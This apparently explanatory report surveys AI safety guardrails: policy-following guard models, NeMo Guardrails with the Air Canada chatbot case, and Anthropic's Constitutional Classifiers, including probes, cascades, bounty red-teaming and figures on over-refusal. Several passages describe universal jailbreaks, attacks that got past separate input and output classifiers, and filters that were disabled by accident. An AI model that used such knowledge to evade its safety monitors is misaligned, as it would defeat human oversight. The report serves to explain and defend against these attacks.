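1. A search program finds the passages of the policy documents most similar to the chatbot's answer.
2. The model, as attacker, argues that the answer breaks those rules or could cause harm. As defender, it then argues that the answer complies or qualifies for an exemption. By default there are two rounds.
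3. As judge, the model scores the answer from 1 to 3 for breaking the rules and from 1 to 3 for practical danger.
4. The program adds the two scores. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

With gpt-oss-20b in every role, CourtGuard had an average F1 of 0.86 across eight datasets. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b averaged 0.78, and WildGuard, which needs only one run per answer, averaged 0.84. On a separate set of human-labeled attacks, CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard both scored about 0.90.

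To test a new policy, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced CourtGuard's safety documents with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and had it judge 100 edits. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b each judged 90 correctly, and plain gpt-oss-20b judged 86 correctly. Both methods work outside the usual safety categories, but a four-edit difference is too small to show that either beats the plain model.

The choice of policy documents may affect accuracy more than the debate does. On JailJudge, a set of jailbreak conversations, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.7% when the researchers added OpenAI's usage policies to those of MLCommons. With both documents, one round of debate scored 89.3%, slightly better than two. Each extra round requires two more runs of the model, so a deployer might reasonably start with one round.

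The scoring rule also limits what CourtGuard can enforce. An answer that plainly breaks a rule but is harmless in practice scores 3 + 1 = 4, which is only borderline. Under the pharmacy's first policy, the chatbot's advice about hay fever tablets would fall into this group, as would many other answers that break the policy. A deployer with rules that forbid harmless answers would have to block borderline answers too, or drop the score for danger.

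### Who answers for the definition of harm

Developers who use gpt-oss-safeguard must write their own definition of harm, whereas Meta supplies one with Llama Guard. Many developers have no experience of writing such a policy. In March 2026 OpenAI published six ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay, with advice from the non-profit Common Sense Media and from everyone.ai. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) calls them a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them. It also notes that they do not include all of OpenAI's own safeguards, so a company that copies them unchanged does not give its users the same protection as ChatGPT's users have.

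When a filter makes a mistake, it can be hard to tell why. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) lists the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both as possible causes. If the pharmacy's Rule C had said only that advice must not depend on "an illness", a guard might have flagged the hay fever answer, since hay fever is an illness. The simplest way to find the cause is to give the same policy and answer to a few trained people. If they also flag the answer, the pharmacy needs to rewrite the rule. If they all pass it, the model probably misinterpreted the rule.

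Even a change in a policy's style can alter verdicts. Palla and colleagues at Spotify had GPT-4o-mini sort playlist requests under differently worded versions of one policy. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version were equally accurate, at about 79%, but gave different verdicts on some requests. They therefore recommend recording every edit to a policy and the reason for it. Deployers of gpt-oss-safeguard can also keep a copy of the model and rerun an old decision, which users of Perspective could never do.

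Such records help the deployer, but not a user who never sees the policy. A company could define criticism of its products as harmful, and its customers would see only a polite refusal. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that people must be able to contest moderation decisions. They think a model should assist human moderators but not replace them, because it cannot take responsibility for a decision. That is realistic for a forum with a few hundred disputed posts. The operator of a chatbot that sends a million answers a day cannot have a person approve each one, but it can publish the rules and have people review complaints.

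Enforcing a policy correctly can also do harm. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* notes that a policy may fail to cover a danger, and that enforcing it may withhold information someone needs. The pharmacy's first policy could withhold such information. Ibuprofen can trigger attacks in some people with asthma, but Rule A forbids personal advice, and the policy lists "With your asthma, avoid ibuprofen" as a violation. A guard that blocked this warning would be applying the policy correctly, and the pharmacy would be responsible for the result.

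## Keeping a company chatbot within its rules with NeMo Guardrails

A company can also be legally responsible when its chatbot misstates the company's rules. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small-claims case about a chatbot's answer on discounted fares.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. According to the website's chatbot, the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page that excluded requests made after travel was complete. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid C$1,630.36 for two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare six days after booking the first. Air Canada refused, although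 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

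The chatbot's answer broke the company's rules, but it was polite and harmless by any toxicity test, so Perspective or Llama Guard would have passed it. General-purpose guards also miss many violations of professional rules. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught only 18% to 30% of the requests that broke the policies of three American bar associations.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit with which companies can build checks for their own rules.

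### From a message to a fixed next step

The toolkit runs between the user and the model. NVIDIA calls each check a rail, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds:

- Input rails check or change the user's message before the model receives it.
- Retrieval rails filter the documents that the application looks up for the model.
- Dialogue rails control how the conversation proceeds.
- Execution rails check tool calls and their results.
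- Output rails check, edit or block the model's answer.

A rail designed for chat may be useless for tool calls. *AgentTrust* (2026) adapted the input check in NeMo Guardrails to vet an agent's commands, and the check blocked 96.2% of the safe ones.

Dialogue rails are what most distinguishes the toolkit from a guard model. Developers write them in Colang, a small language that mixes English and Python. They name the things a user might want (intents), give a few example messages for each, and write flows, which are short scripts for what happens next. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes three stages:

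1. The software finds the five example messages closest in meaning to the user's message. It puts them in a prompt and asks the model to name the user's intent.
2. If a flow covers that intent, the flow determines the next step. Otherwise the software gives the model the five most relevant flows, and the model chooses a step.
3. The chatbot replies with the developer's fixed text for that step, or the model writes a reply.

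### A bank's assistant and a question about investments

Suppose a bank's assistant may explain accounts but must not recommend investments. The developer defines an intent called "ask for investment advice", with examples such as "Should I buy shares?" and "Is gold a good bet right now?" A flow responds to this intent with a fixed message. A customer then types, "I have £5,000 sitting in my current account. Would an index fund be smarter?"

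1. The software finds the five closest examples. Three are about investment advice and two about savings accounts.
2. The model labels the message "ask for investment advice".
3. The flow for that intent makes the fixed message the next step, so the model has no chance to give an opinion on index funds.
4. The customer reads, "I can't recommend investments, but I can book you a call with an adviser."

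The limit depends on the label the model chooses in step 2. If it had chosen "ask about savings accounts", the assistant would have followed the flow for savings, and the model might have recommended the index fund in its answer.

Even when the intent of a customer's message is labeled correctly, the assistant's answer can still break the bank's rules. A customer might ask what interest a savings account pays and get the correct figure followed by a suggestion to buy shares instead. To catch that, the bank also needs an output rail, such as a guard model that checks the answer against the bank's written policy.

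Instead of defining intents, the bank could use NVIDIA's topic-control model. According to NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, the model receives written rules and the conversation, then labels the latest user message "on-topic" or "off-topic". NVIDIA trained it on about 1,000 synthetic conversations in fields such as travel and law. The bank would not have to write dozens of examples, but this model also checks only the user's question.

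### Checking an answer against its source

A topic limit would not have helped Air Canada, since an airline's chatbot should discuss bereavement fares. The toolkit's fact-checking rail, which is meant for chatbots that look up passages in company documents before they answer, is a better fit. According to NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, the software prompts a language model to judge whether the passages support the finished answer. A "yes" is scored as 1 and a "no" as 0, and the chatbot refuses to respond if the score is below 0.5. The software also blocks the answer if the checking model reaches its word limit before giving a verdict, as reasoning models sometimes do.

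In Moffatt's case, the passage would have been the bereavement page, which excluded requests made after travel. The chatbot's answer allowed them, so a working check would have blocked it. Moffatt would then have had to read the page or phone the airline, which is inconvenient but much better than relying on a false promise. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would pay full fare.

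The check could still have failed. It is off by default, so the developer has to switch it on for each kind of answer that needs it. The application also has to find the right page. If it had found an old help article that still gave the 90-day rule, the answer would have matched the article and passed.

The source can also be unclear. Air Canada's page ruled out requests once travel was complete. Moffatt had bought separate one-way tickets to Toronto and back, and first applied on November 17, after the first flight but one day before the second. It is hard to say whether travel was complete, and the tribunal did not need to decide. If a chatbot had told Moffatt, "You can still apply before your return flight", a checking model could reasonably have accepted or rejected the answer. Only the airline could have settled the question, by rewriting the page.

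Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. If an employee wrote the answer as a fixed reply, the mistake was in the company's own text. NeMo Guardrails can also send fixed replies, so someone needs to check them against the company's policies before launch and whenever a policy changes.

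For questions with no source document, the toolkit can check whether the model's answers are consistent. By default, it has the model answer the same question two more times and compares the first answer with the others. Invented details tend to vary between attempts. However, a model that had learned the wrong refund rule would probably repeat it each time, and the wrong answer would pass the check.

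### How well topic limits work

Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, tested intent matching on 231 banking messages with 77 possible intents. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, named the right intent for 77% of messages, or 82% when the software also accepted labels close in meaning to the right one. Accepting close labels raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score from 38% to 73%, because the model often expressed the right intent in different words.

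text-davinci-003 was right 50% of the time with one example per intent and 65% of the time with three. Many of its mistakes may have been harmless, such as confusing two similar questions about cards. Current models would probably do better. The test didn't measure how often a forbidden topic got through.

*Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports a 2025 test in which NVIDIA added guardrails one at a time to a chatbot that answered questions about a company, using 215 test conversations.

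| Guardrails | Policy violations detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model only | 75.0% | 0.91 s |
| With harm filters on messages and answers | 83.0% | 1.29 s |
| With jailbreak detection as well | 89.1% | 1.36 s |
| With topic control as well | 98.9% | 1.44 s |

The model handled three quarters of the violations with only its instructions. Topic control, the last guardrail added, cut the share of violations that got through from 10.9% to 1.1% and took less than a tenth of a second. This is an impressive result for so little delay, but it comes from the vendor, NVIDIA, which gives no false positive rate, and a chatbot that refused every question would score 100% on the same measure.

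In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien of NVIDIA used a test whose policies include bans on financial and tax advice, along with general safety and prompt injection. They reported F1, which takes false alarms into account. WildGuard, which learned a fixed set of harms, scored 0.60. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.87 after they trained it on WildGuard's data to give a verdict directly, and 0.88 after they trained it to reason first.

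Reasoning helped more on a second test, in which some policies allow things that a guard would normally flag, such as slurs in a game. It raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.88, or to 0.84 when limited to a single sentence to save time. A bank with a simple ban on investment advice could therefore choose a fast guard without losing much accuracy, while a company with unusual exceptions might want the slower one.

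Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* documents the toolkit as part of a commercial product, so the company's benchmarks are a vendor's tests. *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (Geada, 2026), also from Red Hat, shows developers how to test a guardrail on large, popular risk datasets. Shared datasets can't reflect one bank's own rules, so the bank would also have to write its own test. That test would need many permitted questions close to the limit, such as "What is an index fund?", to measure how often the assistant refuses them.

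### How well answer checking works

Rebedea and colleagues tested the fact-checking rail in 2023 on answers paired with source passages. Half of the answers were correct, and the other half were correct answers that a model had rewritten to look similar but no longer match the source. The rail judged 80% of the answers correctly with either text-davinci-003 or GPT-3.5-turbo as the checking model.

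The NeMo Guardrails paper tested the consistency check on 20 questions with a false premise, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was founded. GPT-3.5-turbo alone recognized the problem or expressed doubt on 13 of them (65%). With the check, this rose to 19 (95%), though the test was small.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent figure from NatWest, a British bank. It describes an assistant for customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments. NatWest built it with other tools, including Amazon's Bedrock filters. In the bank's own tests, the output checks recognized invented content with more than 95% accuracy.

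Even a check that is right 95% of the time can block many good answers. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers lack support in the source, and the check is equally accurate on supported and unsupported answers. It blocks about 48 of the 50 unsupported answers and also about 48 of the 950 supported ones, so half the refusals are mistakes. At the 80% accuracy of 2023, it would block 40 unsupported answers and 190 supported ones. A company could block fewer good answers by showing doubtful answers with a warning and a link to the source, and refusing only where a mistake would be expensive, as with refunds.

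### The added delay

Rebedea and colleagues estimated that the three stages of a dialogue rail take about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain answer. Each stage needs the result of the one before, so the stages must run in order. The fact-checking rail adds another model call, and the consistency check adds several.

The delay varies widely between systems. In NVIDIA's test, small models built for the purpose added about half a second in total. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the toolkit's default rails raised the median time to screen a security log from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The shorter time was for a one-word verdict, whereas each log that passed the default rails needed three model calls in a row, all much longer. Few customers would wait 14 seconds for every reply in a chat window.

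A company can check its chatbot's answers with AlignScore, a small model built for that task. NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration* describes it as much faster than asking a language model to do the check, but the company has to run AlignScore on its own servers.

### When the customer only gets a refusal

Each topic a company forbids makes its chatbot more likely to refuse someone who needs help. In the Red Hat tutorial *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, Etikala (2026) warns that a bank's assistant without guardrails might explain check fraud or help a customer bake a chocolate cake. Sharing the recipe would do the bank almost no harm, so it hardly justifies a strict rule that might also block real questions. The bank could reserve fixed refusals for subjects with legal consequences, such as investment advice, and instruct the model to steer off-topic conversations back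 to banking.

Suppose a customer writes, "I put my redundancy money into an investment a man on the phone told me about, and it's gone. I can't face telling my wife." The assistant might label this "ask for investment advice" because it mentions an investment, and reply, "I can't discuss that." That reply would end the conversation with a customer who has just reported a fraud and may be in danger. A topic-control model could make the same mistake, because its rules forbid talk of investments.

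The developer can prevent this by defining an intent for customers in distress, with a flow that connects them to a person, and giving that flow precedence over the topic limits. NatWest's assistant uses a separate model that checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, and directs them to another channel, such as a phone line to a specialist team. Atreya and colleagues report precision and recall above 90% in all the main situations that call for a handoff. At 90% recall, the assistant would miss one in ten of the customers it should hand over.

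Automated tests are also a poor way to judge how such conversations feel to customers. When Atreya and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the assistant's conversations, it agreed with the bank's experts 79% to 92% of the time on qualities such as accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% on empathy and frustration. A bank therefore needs people to read a sample of the conversations that ended in a refusal.

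NatWest's assistant also blocks messages that are not in English. That makes it easier to test and harder to attack, but a scam victim who writes in Polish might be blocked before the assistant detects that they need help.

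## Stopping an answer while it is being written with Constitutional Classifiers

Most chatbots show an answer word by word as the model writes it, so a filter that needs the whole answer first would make the user wait. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers score an answer as it appears and can stop it mid-sentence. The company built them for the narrow purpose of keeping its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

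Constitutional Classifiers mainly target the universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic reasons that a person without expertise would need help with dozens of questions, over weeks or months, to make a biological weapon. A trick that works only briefly, or worsens the model's answers, would help that person much less than one that works every time.

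### A list of allowed and forbidden material

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) presented the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It starts from a written list of rules, which they call a constitution. The constitution for chemical weapons lists both forbidden material, such as help with obtaining or producing restricted chemicals, and permitted material, such as school chemistry, cleaning products and the chemistry of baking. Anthropic's blog post about the system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

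gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy each time it judges a text. Constitutional Classifiers learn the policy in training instead, from examples that language models write:

1. A model without the usual training to avoid harm writes questions on every topic in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Language models and other software translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks.
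4. The researchers add ordinary harmless questions, which they collected from contractors and not from Claude's users, and train the classifiers on the whole set.

The permitted half of the list keeps the classifiers from treating every mention of a chemical as a threat. IBM included harmless prompts about discrimination in Granite Guardian's training data for the same reason.

To change the policy, Anthropic edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers. This takes longer than editing a prompt, but nobody has to label thousands of dangerous texts by hand. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such update for a later model.

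### Scoring the answer as it appears

The 2025 system had an input classifier for the user's message and an output classifier for the answer. After every token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, given the text so far. If the estimate passed a threshold, the application stopped the answer.

Suppose a student asks about mustard gas. The answer begins with the gas's history in the First World War, and the classifier's score stays near 0.02. If the next paragraph starts to explain how to produce the gas, the score rises, and the system stops the answer when the score passes the threshold, leaving the student with only the history.

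The application can't take back words it has already shown, and it won't resume an answer it has stopped. A single high score therefore settles the matter, however low the scores before it were. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. They began by grading the classifier on its score at each token, then gradually shifted to grading it on the highest score so far:

highest score so far = max(score at token 1, …, score at token t).

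Stopping an answer midway also creates a new kind of failure, in which the classifier correctly blocks an answer but only after the user has received harmful information. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to attacks, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They took each answer that the output classifier had blocked, cut it off at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold, and had a language model judge whether the remaining text was harmful. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attacks, the user would already have received harmful information.

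The software around the classifier can also fail. During testing, a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

### The results in January 2025

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for use in a real product.

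Partial success still matters, and Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and a person completes each one with 95% probability given full instructions and 50% given half the detail. Their most successful participant got full detail on six of the ten questions, so they assumed full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest. The chance of completing a step is then

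0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 2 in a million (0.77⁵⁰). The calculation assumes that one failed step ends the project. A real person could try again or ask a different question, so the benefit is probably much smaller. The calculation still shows why Anthropic worries more about reliable jailbreaks than occasional leaks.

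The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. When they tested 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with the classifiers. Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant. But a filter can only add refusals, so if the researchers ran the same answers with and without the classifiers, the 19 extra refusals were real and only their exact rate is uncertain, at somewhere between about 0.2% and 0.6%. A broader policy also leads to more wrong refusals. With the prototype's constitution, which was not limited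 to chemical weapons, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one of its eight questions spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. No one got past all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Their task was easier than a real attacker's because they got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

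### Judging the answer together with the question

The 2025 output classifier received only the answer, as Perspective did, and the input classifier received only the question. In further testing, Anthropic found attacks that got past both classifiers because neither received the whole conversation.

The attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. An attacker would therefore have got worse instructions, but the gap between the two figures suggests that someone could find an attack that weakens the model even less.

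Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first judges the question alone. Then, as the model writes, it judges the question together with the answer so far, after each batch of tokens. It needed no special training, because the researchers found that their usual input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. But it ran a larger model on every answer, so the safeguard used about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced.

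### A first stage that escalates

To reduce the computation required, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the large one, an arrangement known as a cascade. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the large classifier, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing time, but the user doesn't notice it, so the researchers could set the first threshold low enough to flag nearly every attack in their internal tests.

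The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If a small check costs 1 unit and a large one 3 units, 1,000 exchanges cost

1,000 × 1 + 100 × 3 = 1,300 units,

instead of 3,000 with the large classifier alone. With newer models and more efficient software, the whole system cost less than a fifth as much as the exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from the newer models and software, which cut the cost to a third before the researchers added the first stage.

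Like OpenAI's cascade for Safety Reasoner, this cascade can't catch what its first stage misses, but its first stage checks for signs of an attack rather than for a subject such as biology.

In the example, the small classifier accounts for 1,000 of the 1,300 units, or 77%, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. To save much more compute, they needed a first stage that used almost none.

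### A probe on the model's own activations

As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally discards after use. These activations contain information about the text so far. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes them as input, so it doesn't need a second language model to process the conversation again.

At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results and adds a constant:

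z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b.

Here the a's are the activations from all the model's layers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A standard formula then turns the raw score z into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 gives 0.95, and a score of −3 gives 0.05. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

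Single tokens can produce stray high scores, and one high score is enough to stop an answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the raw scores of the latest 16 tokens:

average at token t = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 20. On its own, the high-scoring token would give a probability of almost 1. The average of all 16 scores is −2.5, which gives a probability of about 0.08, so the answer continues. A harmful passage raises many scores in a row, which raises the average. In the researchers' tests, windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. The live system uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

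Training the probe was also difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer often begins with harmless sentences. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph about the history of chemistry, and only one later becomes harmful. With ordinary training, the probe would learn to score that paragraph at about 0.5, since it appears once in a harmful example and once in a harmless one.

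Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe's averaged score is high:

weight of token t = e^(average at t) / sum of e^(average) over all tokens.

The probe's total error (its loss) is the sum of its errors at each token, each multiplied by its weight. If a harmful exchange has just two scored positions, with averages of −3 and 2, their weights are 0.7% and 99.3%, so the low score on the harmless opening adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange with the same averages, nearly all the weight would fall on the second score, which is a false alarm, and training would correct it strongly. This matches live use, where one false alarm can cut off the rest of the answer.

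The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with each classifier's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, only slightly more than against a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the Haiku classifier did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything by itself.

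Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, which most companies that rent a model don't have. The probe must also be trained for the particular model it monitors. A deployer who runs an open model can train and run a probe with tools such as *Undercurrent* (2026), which can cut off an answer midway. Activations vary slightly with the precision of the arithmetic and the number of requests processed at once, but *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), which trained 768 probes, found this variation harmless for probes that judge the user's prompt.

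Unfamiliar kinds of text are a more serious problem. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes and separate classifiers worked well together to detect cyberattack requests. But both had trouble with inputs unlike their training data, and an attacker will try to write such inputs.

### The final score

The finished system uses the probe as its first stage and a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 as its second. It works like this:

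1. While Claude writes, the probe updates its score at every token.
2. If the score stays below the first threshold, the answer continues. This covers about 94.5% of traffic.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the classifier judges the question and the answer so far.
4. The system combines the two raw scores and stops the answer if the result is too high.

The combined score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

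For example, if the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −5, the result is −0.6, or a probability of about 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer continues. If the classifier gives 1 instead, the result is 2.1, or a probability of about 0.89, and the answer stops.

Combining the two scores works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. The exact weights matter little, since equal weights did almost as well in the researchers' tests.

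### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared the finished system with the three earlier designs. They counted a serious failure when one attack got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | Relative compute | Refusals on real traffic | Serious failures / red-team queries | Failures per 1,000 queries |
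|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The finished system needs about an eighth of the cascade's computing power. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

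The improvement in the refusal rate depends on which earlier system it is compared with. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of January 2025, but that older figure came from a small sample and a different model. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, the drop is 32%, and the exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less often than the finished system. These rates were also measured differently, since those for the older designs cover the first week after each launch, while the 0.05% comes from a month-long trial of the new system on real traffic.

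By any of these measures, few users have an answer blocked. But if real attempts to get help with a weapon are very rare, most of the refusals will still be mistakes. A company might reasonably accept those mistakes for weapons, but they would be harder to justify for a rule against discussing a competitor's prices.

### How strong is the robustness claim?

The last column of the table seems to show that the finished system is the most robust, but its rate rests on a single failure. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.7 failures on average. If failures occur independently at that rate, the chance of seeing one or none is

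e^(−1.74) × (1 + 1.74) ≈ 0.48.

Without any improvement, the researchers would still have had about an even chance of a result this good, so the test doesn't establish a difference between the two systems. At the separate classifiers' failure rate, the same number of queries would produce about 3.7 failures on average, and the chance of one or none would be about 12%, which suggests an improvement over the separate classifiers but is not conclusive.

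The evidence for judging questions and answers together is somewhat better. The three systems that do so had a combined eight failures in about 993,000 queries, while the separate classifiers had 13 in 695,000. If the designs were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the new designs' favor about one time in 20.

These calculations assume that the tests were equally hard, but they were not. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with grading guides. These changes probably helped attackers. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so participants may have reported fewer attacks that worked on six or seven of the eight. The systems also protected different Claude models.

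The number of queries is an odd measure of robustness because a participant may send thousands while refining one idea, so 198,000 queries represent far fewer separate attempts. Measuring by time spent doesn't favor the finished system either, since its one failure took 30 hours to find, while the cascade's failures took an average of 33 hours.

Paid participants in Anthropic's program found no universal jailbreak for the finished system. They also found none for the cascade, which they tested with nearly three times as many queries. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the program found at least one for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The program's results are therefore weak evidence that the finished system has no universal jailbreak, especially since its test was shorter.

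Computer Weekly reports that the UK's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. A delay of hours will deter casual attackers. It matters less to a determined group with months to work, unless the company detects the attack and fixes the weakness in the meantime.

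### Checking again after the answer

A classifier that runs while an answer is being written has to judge unfinished text quickly, and each false alarm cuts off a user's answer. Checking the answer after it is finished avoids both problems. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had given such checks less priority for weapons-related misuse because the results had not been useful enough to act on. In June it began using a check of this kind for all types of misuse.

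*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a short instruction after each reply has Claude assess the conversation, name any harm and rate how urgently a person should review it. Like the probe, this takes little extra compute because it reuses computation from the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, it caught 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. That false positive rate is too high for a filter that stops answers, but a company can sort these flags by priority before anyone reads them. As with OpenAI's delayed checks, the user already has the answer when the assessment runs.

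### Traffic that bypasses the classifiers

As of February 2026, Anthropic ran the classifiers on its more capable models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, but not on Haiku 4.5 or older models that it considered less dangerous. It also exempts some customers after checking them by hand, since a vaccine researcher may need the same information as an attacker. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions.

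Other traffic bypassed the classifiers by accident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both blocking and logging from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside firms that hired them did not screen them well enough to keep out even low-skilled attackers.

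Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The red-team failure rates measure only how well the classifiers work when they are running, so they could not have revealed this gap. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, that a system must check every access, applies to text filters too.

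## False alarms and fallback in the Claude Fable 5 release

Anthropic's earlier classifiers for weapons questions blocked so little ordinary traffic that few users noticed them. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, came with much broader classifiers, and users began complaining on the first day. Anthropic has revised the classifiers several times since. It has published clear figures on how far blocking has fallen, but much less about how many dangerous requests the classifiers miss.

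### What the filters covered at launch

Anthropic judged its new model good enough at cyberattacks and biology research to help people do serious harm, so it released the model in two forms. It gave a small group of vetted organizations Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed. It gave everyone else Fable 5, the same model with a new set of classifiers that extended the company's earlier ones.

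The classifiers covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When they flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions included a fallback.

The biology filter was especially broad. Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus and said it hoped to narrow the filter soon.

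### What fallback does to a conversation

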